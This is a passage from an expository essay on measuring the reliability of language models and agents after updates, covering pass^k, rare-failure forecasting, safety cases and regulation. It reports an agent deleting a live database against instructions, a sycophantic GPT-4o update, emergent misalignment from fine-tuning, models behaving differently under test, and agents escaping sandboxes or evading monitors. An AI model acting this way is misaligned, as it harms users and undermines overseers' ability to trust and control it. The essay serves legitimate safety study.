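A deterministic program either always fails on a given input or never does, but a language model can fail on some runs of a prompt and not others, so a single prompt can have its own failure probability. If an assistant gives the wrong dose in 3 per cent of its answers to one question, a tester can estimate that figure by asking the question a thousand times. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then the average of these failure probabilities over prompts.

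### Removing the randomness

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software draws each token. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Willison (2025), a programmer quoting a 2025 investigation by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the main cause is the varying load on the server.

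A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference like this can change which one ranks higher, and the text that follows may differ too. Thinking Machines Lab published code that keeps the calculation the same whatever the batch size.

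Removing the randomness from a model's output makes the model repeatable, which helps engineers reproduce and study a failure, but it does not make the model dependable. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model gives the right one a probability of 60 per cent, removing the randomness makes it right every time, but if the probability is 40 per cent, the model becomes wrong every time. A reworded question is also a different prompt, and the model may answer it differently.

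### Success once and success every time

Pass@k is the probability that a model succeeds on a task in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The table compares two imaginary models with the same average success rate.

| Measure | Fails at random on 10% of runs of every task | Always fails on the same 10% of tasks |
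|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Success on at least one of eight tries | 99.999999% | 90% |
| Success on all eight tries | 43% | 90% |

Most real models fall between the two. The two models look the same on a benchmark that reports only the first row, although they would need different fixes. Repeating the task and comparing the answers would expose the first model's mistakes but none of the second's.

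Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. A programmer who has good tests can generate eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits an agent that issues refunds, because each customer gets only one of the runs, and a success for one customer does not make up for a failure with another.

Long tasks resemble pass^k, because each step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time if one mistake ruins the result. To complete the task 99 per cent of the time, it would have to make only about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. This calculation underestimates agents that can notice and repair their own mistakes. If the same agent repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete the task about 90 per cent of the time.

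METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, combines task length and reliability in one measure, the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon. To see how much the two horizons can differ, suppose that a model has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/10).

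| Success rate demanded | Longest task that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

This model's time horizon could be a day at one required success rate and under a minute at a higher one. Real models may not follow this curve, since some long tasks are simple and some short ones are beyond them. But a time horizon is incomplete without its success rate, just as a pfd is incomplete without a confidence level.

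### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system, to carry out a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a success rate leaves out much of what people need to know about agents. In one of their examples, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. A success rate would count the deletion as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

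They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: the agent still succeeds when tools break, data formats change or a user rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
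- Safety: the agent seldom breaks its rules, and does little harm when it does.

Safety is left out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent could still have a high average.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. Further runs used reworded instructions, renamed data fields, or tools that failed with 20 per cent probability.

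One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, although accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Even the latest models still produced inconsistent outcomes across repeated runs, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many failed when the request was rephrased.

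In recent models, stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate. On the general tasks, however, it had become no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it was worse. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell from this which fifth of the tasks to check.

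The study covers two benchmarks and one way of connecting the models to tools, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline set, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' accuracy and calibration improved on these tasks, because the original set had penalised some confident and correct answers. A wrong answer key is a specification error, like the one behind the Warsaw landing.

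The sample is also far too small to reveal rare, severe failures. Even if an agent broke no serious rule in any of its 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), the test-length formula would show only that its rate of such violations is below about 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Five runs of one task also provide less evidence about new tasks than runs of five different tasks would. The study is good evidence about inconsistency and sensitivity to wording, which are common enough to appear in samples of this size.

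Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the more reliable it should have to be. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is not acceptable as an unattended system.

### Forecasting rare failures

A model that fails on one query in a million will fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries. A developer who tests it on 1,000 queries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from small samples.

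An ordinary test records whether one output was harmful. But each query has its own probability of producing a harmful output, called its elicitation probability, which can be measured even when it is tiny. For example, a developer can find the probability of a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the sentence. Testing a thousand queries then gives a separate probability for each one, even if every output was harmless.

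1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the distribution expected in use, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a line for many distributions.
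4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the hypothetical example below, the first two rows are test results and the rest are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query produces the harmful output |
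|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

The total risk depends on all the queries, not just the worst one. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63 per cent.

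To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the results of large sets of queries from small ones and compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid a shutdown.

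Butler and Finelli's extrapolation for flight software covered about eleven powers of ten, and nobody could check it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three and checked the results, so their evidence is much better within that range. A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a safety claim. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six powers of ten and would depend on ten data points and the line staying straight. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, although forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment that counted any output with a telltale keyword.

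The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses, either of which would change the distribution.

If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in the two, a clean record is evidence only about its behaviour in tests, even if the test queries are realistic. A developer who suspects this is in a similar position to Salako and Zhao's assessor, whose confidence fell as a perfect record grew.

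### Are wrong answers unavoidable?

The standard taxonomy treats faults as unavoidable, based on experience. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, for one kind of language model. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew.

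The theorem concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text and have had no further training. It assumes that this text contains no false statements. Its central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Let V be the number of plausible valid statements and F the number of plausible false ones. An examiner turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/F. Half of the classifier's test examples are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are falsehoods drawn at random. If the classifier is wrong with probability m, the model's own error rate is at least

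2m − V/F − δ.

The last term measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

1. Let a be the share of falsehoods that the classifier accepts. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/F, so it produces accepted falsehoods at a rate of at least a.
2. Let r be the probability that the training distribution gives to rejected statements. The model gives the rejected statements a total probability of at least r − δ. Valid statements can account for at most V/F of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/F. The model therefore produces rejected falsehoods at a rate of at least r − δ − V/F.
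3. The classifier's error rate m is the average of a and r, so a + r = 2m. Adding the two rates gives the bound.

The bound is high for facts like birthdays. No pattern reveals the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, so for such people the classifier can only guess and m is close to one half. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, such people will come up roughly as often as the share of training examples about people who appear exactly once. If that share is 20 per cent, a base model should give false birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time. The full theorem subtracts some small terms, and with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, it gives at least 18 per cent, minus δ.

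This figure depends on the operational profile. It applies when questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, and users who ask mainly about famous people will see fewer errors. It also depends on what counts as true. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2024 framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as anything the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 theorem allows any division of statements into valid and false.

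A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, because "I don't know" counts as a valid response. The program abstains far more often than the training text does, so its δ is large and the bound does not force it to make errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their theorem is an absolute statement about calibrated models that imitate text, and it does not show that a finished product must make errors.

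A model's error rate means little without the share of questions it answers, since a model that always abstains makes no errors but is as useless as a protection system that shuts down the reactor at every fluctuation. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have been rewarding the wrong balance between answering and abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention.

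They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would lose one point on average by answering. This would let a buyer choose how cautious a model should be. The scheme works only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had barely improved on general tasks.

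### Turning figures into decisions

Several developers and researchers want to use a safety case to decide whether to release a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The main claim is often absolute in form, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", so the decision-maker also needs to know how much confidence it deserves.

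Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on three subclaims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within another five, and the shutdown would take one more. The argument also had four supporting assumptions, for a total of seven components.

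One simple way to combine the seven probabilities is to multiply them, which is correct if the components are independent. Another is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100 per cent, as in the earlier example of the proof checker, which gives a lower bound. Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values as low as 60 per cent, for the monitoring claim. With their values, the product was about 20 per cent and the lower bound was zero. To reach 95 per cent by either method, every component would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for claims about future events. A complete safety case also has many more parts, and with 100 equally uncertain components, each would need about 99.95 per cent.

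These calculations may be too pessimistic. The same staff and budget support all three subclaims, so their failures are probably linked, and multiplication then gives the wrong answer. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts does not require it. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because writing down another uncertain assumption lowers the result even if the argument already relied on it. Neither formula accounts for the confidence that separate lines of evidence for the same claim could add. Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful because it directs attention to the weakest parts of an argument.

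A developer can also make a weaker claim. "No cyber risk" is hard to support, but a stated limit on the probability of damage above some amount might justify more confidence. The licensing of Sizewell B relied on the same trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

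The guidelines cover this training stage and not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and install monitors that can automatically pause a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies on several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes that isolate a model from other computers. Extra layers, like separately written programs, help less the more often they fail together, and a capable agent that escapes a sandbox may also be good at evading a monitor.

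A blocking threshold turns a measured rate into a yes-or-no decision, but only if the developer can measure the rate precisely enough. Suppose a developer will continue training only if a model takes a harmful action in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 tasks without a harmful action. Training keeps changing the model, so if those tasks come from the training run itself, many of the results will come from earlier versions.

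## What past evidence is worth after a system has changed

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) belongs to one version of a system under one operational profile. Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the program reads 46,052 X-rays in a year without a mistake. By the test-length formula, the hospital can be 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Then the supplier releases a new version, and the hospital switches to it. The year's record is evidence about the old version, and the formula has no term for how similar the new version is.

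Frequent updates make this worse. If the supplier released a new version every month, each version would process at most about 3,800 X-rays at this hospital. A month without a mistake would support a pfd no lower than about 1.2 in 1,000 at the same confidence, however many years the hospital had used the product.

### Four kinds of change

In the input-space model, a program's pfd can change because the inputs change or because the program does.

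| Change | Example at the hospital | Premise that it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The hospital opens a children's ward | Future inputs have the same distribution as past ones |
| Replacement by a retrained version | The supplier trains a new model on more X-rays | Past and future inputs go to the same program |
| Weight updates during use | The program adjusts its weights every night to fit the doctors' corrections | The chance of failure stays constant, and outcomes are independent |
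| Memory or context, with fixed weights | An assistant keeps notes on each doctor and rereads them with every case | The output depends only on the current request |

Distribution shift can cause an unchanged system to fail. The engineers of the first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight.

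A program that updates its own weights is a slightly different program every day. The trials also depend on one another, because the X-rays it reads each day affect how it reads later ones. If doctors trust the program and stop correcting it, it may train on its uncorrected mistakes as if they were correct and become more likely to repeat them.

Changes to memory and context are less obvious because the weights stay the same. A supplier can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before every conversation, and change its behaviour for all users within hours. An assessor can partly deal with this by treating the instructions and stored notes as part of the input, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for software that keeps data between resets. But if nobody clears the notes, a doctor's whole history with the assistant becomes a single input that will never occur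 again.

### Starting again or trusting the update

The strictest policy is to discard the old record. Daniels and Tudor hold that after any change to the software, the experiment must start again, unless someone can justify why the earlier data are still valid. A claim then covers only the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same operational profile. IEC 61508 similarly requires evidence from past use to come from an identical system under identical conditions.

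Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one could reasonably call this rule too severe. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability but say this is rare. A good record of a nearly identical system is therefore still relevant, though a little less so, and it is hard to calculate how much less.

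Daniels and Tudor's exception could make their rule less strict for ordinary software. If a programmer changes the wording of a printed report, an engineer can often show from the code that the shutdown logic does not depend on it. The exception is much harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining may alter every weight, and nobody can identify any behaviour that the change could not have affected.

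*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes a common practice in which developers replace a language model by changing only its name in the software that calls it, assuming that the newer model is strictly better and will keep all the old one's abilities. Models can also change without the developer's choosing. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted models update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address at which customers reach the model, so a customer may not know that there is a new version to test.

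### An old record plus a belief in improvement

A third policy is to keep the old record but state how confident one is that the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what an assessor can then claim. They define c as her confidence that the new version's pfd is no higher than the old one's, and assume she knows nothing else about the new version before it is tested.

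Suppose she knows that the old pfd is exactly 0.001, and c is 0.9.

1. If the new version is no worse, its pfd is at most 0.001.
2. If it is worse, nothing she knows prevents it from failing on every demand.
3. The chance that it fails on the next demand is therefore at most 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009.

If a system fails once in 1,000 demands and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that its replacement is no worse, she can claim only that the replacement will fail at most about once in ten demands. If she were certain, the bound would be one in 1,000, the same as the old system's failure rate, because knowing that the replacement is no worse does not show that it is better.

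The same limit applies to claims stated as confidence levels. Suppose tests of version one gave 99 per cent confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and the developer is 90 per cent sure that version two is no worse. If both beliefs are true, version two's pfd is also below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 1 and 10 per cent add up to 11 per cent, so the developer can be at least 89 per cent confident in that claim. Perfect knowledge of version one would raise this figure only to 90 per cent, because version one's record sets no limit on how bad version two could be if it is worse.

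The doubts add up with each update. If the developer is 90 per cent sure of each of five updates, the guaranteed confidence falls from 99 to 49 per cent. To keep it at 90 per cent through a year of monthly updates, the developer would have to be about 99.25 per cent sure of each one.

Testing the new version quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities. In the table, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old pfd is at most 0.001 and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. In the last column, the assessor also believes the old version has a 50 per cent chance of being perfect.

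| Demands handled by the new version without failure | Highest chance of failure on the next demand | Highest chance if the old version may be perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

Ten successes make it very unlikely that the new version always fails. However, no number of successes brings the middle column below 0.001, because the assessor's beliefs never commit her to a lower pfd. The last column has no such floor. If the old version is perfect and the new one is no worse, the new one must be perfect too, and her two beliefs together give this at least a 40 per cent probability. The first two policies don't account for this difference between kinds of old evidence. The difference puts trained networks at a disadvantage, because their known mistakes rule out perfection.

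Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can be too optimistic if she starts from her beliefs about the old version's pfd and updates them with tests of the new one, even if she is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴. If she gives the new version the same two possibilities, 1,000 successful tests practically rule out 10⁻² and leave her with an estimate of about 10⁻⁴. But if the old pfd was 10⁻², the new one could be about 1.4 × 10⁻³, which would give the new version a 25 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Allowing for this raises her estimate to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴.

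If assessors have only a weak belief that the new system is better, they may need more testing than if they started afresh. In one of the paper's examples, with c at 0.9, 100,000 successes bring the estimated pfd down to 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. The ordinary formula requires about 40,400 successes to show the same figure with 99 per cent confidence. The two results do not measure quite the same thing, but the comparison suggests that a past record does not always reduce the testing needed.

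### When the surroundings change instead

The mathematics also applies when the system stays the same but its environment changes. The assessor then needs to be confident that the new environment is no harder than the old one, a belief that proved wrong for Ariane 5.

Salako and colleagues consider moving driverless cars from one city to another. For each city, the developer is 90 per cent confident that the fatal accident rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate in the new city is below 10⁻⁸, roughly the human rate. If the developer ignored the old city, this would take about 76 million miles in the new one without a fatal accident. If the developer is 95 per cent sure that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one, their formula gives the following distances.

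| Miles in the old city without a fatal accident | Miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old record helps at first, but an extremely long one weakens the case for safety in the new city. Cars with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per mile would probably have had one within 10 billion miles, so a perfect record over that distance suggests an even lower rate in the old city. The developer's beliefs allow his 5 per cent doubt to apply entirely to cars that are nearly perfect in the old city but slightly too dangerous in the new one. He could avoid this strange result by justifying a further belief, for example that the chance of the new city being no worse doesn't depend on the rate in the old one.

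### Grounds for believing in an improvement

All of this depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had estimated it. For a repaired bug, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That value would limit any claim carried over from the old version to 50 per cent confidence.

Some changes justify more confidence that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to a shutdown system, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. Its probability of failure on demand is then no higher under any operational profile. Salako and colleagues still leave some doubt, because adding safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe. A better development process is weaker evidence. It tends to produce better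 systems, but the new system may be an unusually poor result of a good process, or the old one may have been an unusually good result of a poor process.

Retraining is more like improving the development process than adding a monitor. The supplier may have good reason to expect fewer mistakes overall, but the new model will usually make some mistakes that the old one did not, so whether it is "no worse" can depend on the customer. Suppose the old X-ray program is wrong on 2 per cent of adults and 2 per cent of children, and the new one on 1 per cent of adults and 6 per cent of children. The update reduces the error rate from 2 to 1.25 per cent at a hospital where 95 per cent of patients are adults, but triples it at a children's hospital.

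### How much a small change can do

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the possible harm from a bad repair is "unbounded". Removing a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 demands lowers the probability of failure on demand by at most 10⁻⁴, but a new fault introduced by the repair could make the system fail every time.

Changes that each look harmless can make a language model worse when combined. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together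 they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, results on standard test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small.

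More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because sycophancy was not one of the failures they checked for. Tests would also have missed the specification error behind the Warsaw landing for this reason. An assessor can be confident that a new version is no worse only in the respects somebody has thought to measure.

A change to a system can also affect its behaviour far beyond the task the developer had in mind. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same kind of code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. A reviewer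 who checked only the code in the training data could not have told the harmful set from the harmless one.

This experiment used deliberately bad examples, so it does not show how often ordinary updates have such effects. The effects may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow fine-tuning is broad but varies from question to question. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to test first, but only among questions already on its list of possible tests.

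### Regressions between ordinary versions

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Suppose an old model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 930. The new model might have corrected 75 old mistakes and made 45 new ones. Its accuracy is three percentage points higher, but its negative flip rate is 5 per cent (45 of 900).

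An update can improve a system overall and still break things that worked. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* tested language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements. Moving back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's, so the update was an overall improvement. A different prompt, based on a detailed marking scheme, produced much higher rates of loss for nearly all the model families, so a customer cannot simply rely on another customer's figures.

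*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined language models that mark essays. Before collecting the results, the researchers predicted that an update would change how strict a model was but not how well its marks agreed with the reference marks. Strictness changed in all five of the updates they studied, but agreement also clearly changed in four. It improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more than that gain from 4.5 to 4.6. A teacher who had found that the first of these updates improved the marking would have been wrong to expect the same of the second.

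Hosted models can change without a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers accessed ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. In that comparison, repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. A difference of a few per cent between versions may therefore be partly random. The earlier studies did not state the smallest change they could reliably detect.

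*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the probability that two consecutive versions treat the same request differently, for example when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. This measure does not detect when a wrong answer replaces a right one, so developers also have to score the answers for correctness.

These studies concern tasks on which models often make mistakes, so they do not show how often an update would harm a system that fails once in 10,000 demands. But they are good evidence against assuming that a new version can do everything the old one could. If an X-ray program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ had a negative flip rate of 1 per cent after an update, its pfd would rise about a hundredfold.

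### How regulators treat change

Some safety rules have long relied on comparison with an existing system. Littlewood and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration's "510(k)" route, which requires the maker of a new medical device to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. Such rules depend on the same belief as c, but don't specify how confident anyone must be in it.

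Aviation guidance mostly avoids the problem by freezing the model. The European regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish training before approval and do not learn in service. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA likewise separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and treats learning systems as a harder problem. A new version then needs its own assurance, much as Daniels and Tudor would want. A frozen model's surroundings can still change, so the European regulator also asks developers to define the conditions in which the model may operate and to monitor whether it stays within them. The European guidance is not legally binding, but in November 2025 the regulator began consulting on more formal specifications.

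A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, so that updates that follow the plan need no new submission. According to FDA guidance completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it for new scanners and to release the new version only if it misses no more than a stated share of collapsed lungs in a fixed test. An update that gives the program a different purpose still needs a new submission.

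In effect, the FDA approves a method for updating a device as well as a particular version of it. A record of successful past updates supports only modest confidence in the next one, so most of the assurance has to come from the tests the plan prescribes. If a manufacturer seeks to show that a new product is equivalent to such a device, the law requires it to compare the product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. Otherwise, a long series of products, each slightly worse than the last, could all count as equivalent.

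The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning, as could happen with the uncorrected X-rays.

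These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The American and European approaches both work best when a provider can describe future changes in advance. A provider can realistically do this for an X-ray program that will need retraining for new scanners. It is much harder for a general-purpose assistant, whose behaviour may change with a new system prompt or with months of notes about one user. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee the effects of its April 2025 update.

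## Keeping a claim true while a system learns

An X-ray program that adjusts its weights every night goes through 1,000 updates in less than three years. Suppose the hospital relies on a property of the program, such as a miss rate below 2 per cent, and each update has a small chance e of breaking it. If the updates are independent and nobody repairs a break, the probability that the property still holds after n updates is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in 1,000, the probability after 1,000 updates is 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require an e of about one in 100,000.

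The chance that a property survives many updates depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in the training software, that the chance of such a flaw is one in 1,000, and that it would spoil every update. The property then has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving all 1,000 updates, because they share a single doubt that counts only once. Separate doubts about each update would add up.

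### A budget for mistakes

A developer seldom knows e, but she can control the chance that a test passes a bad update. Suppose she requires every version to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻³, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a version that does not meet this requirement. She can allow an error probability of 2.5 per cent for the first update, 1.25 per cent for the second, and half the previous value for each one after that. The total then stays below 5 per cent, however many updates follow. As with the earlier sums of doubts, this bound holds even if the test results depend on one another.

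By the test-length formula, each halving of the allowance adds about 693 failure-free demands to the next test. The allowance doesn't need to shrink this fast. If she instead allows the kth update an error probability of 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1), the total still stays below 5 per cent, and the tests grow much more slowly.

| Update | Failure-free demands if the allowance halves each time | Failure-free demands if the allowance is 5% ÷ k(k + 1) |
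|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 10th | 9,900 | 7,700 |
| 100th | 72,300 | 12,200 |
| 1,000th | 696,000 | 16,800 |
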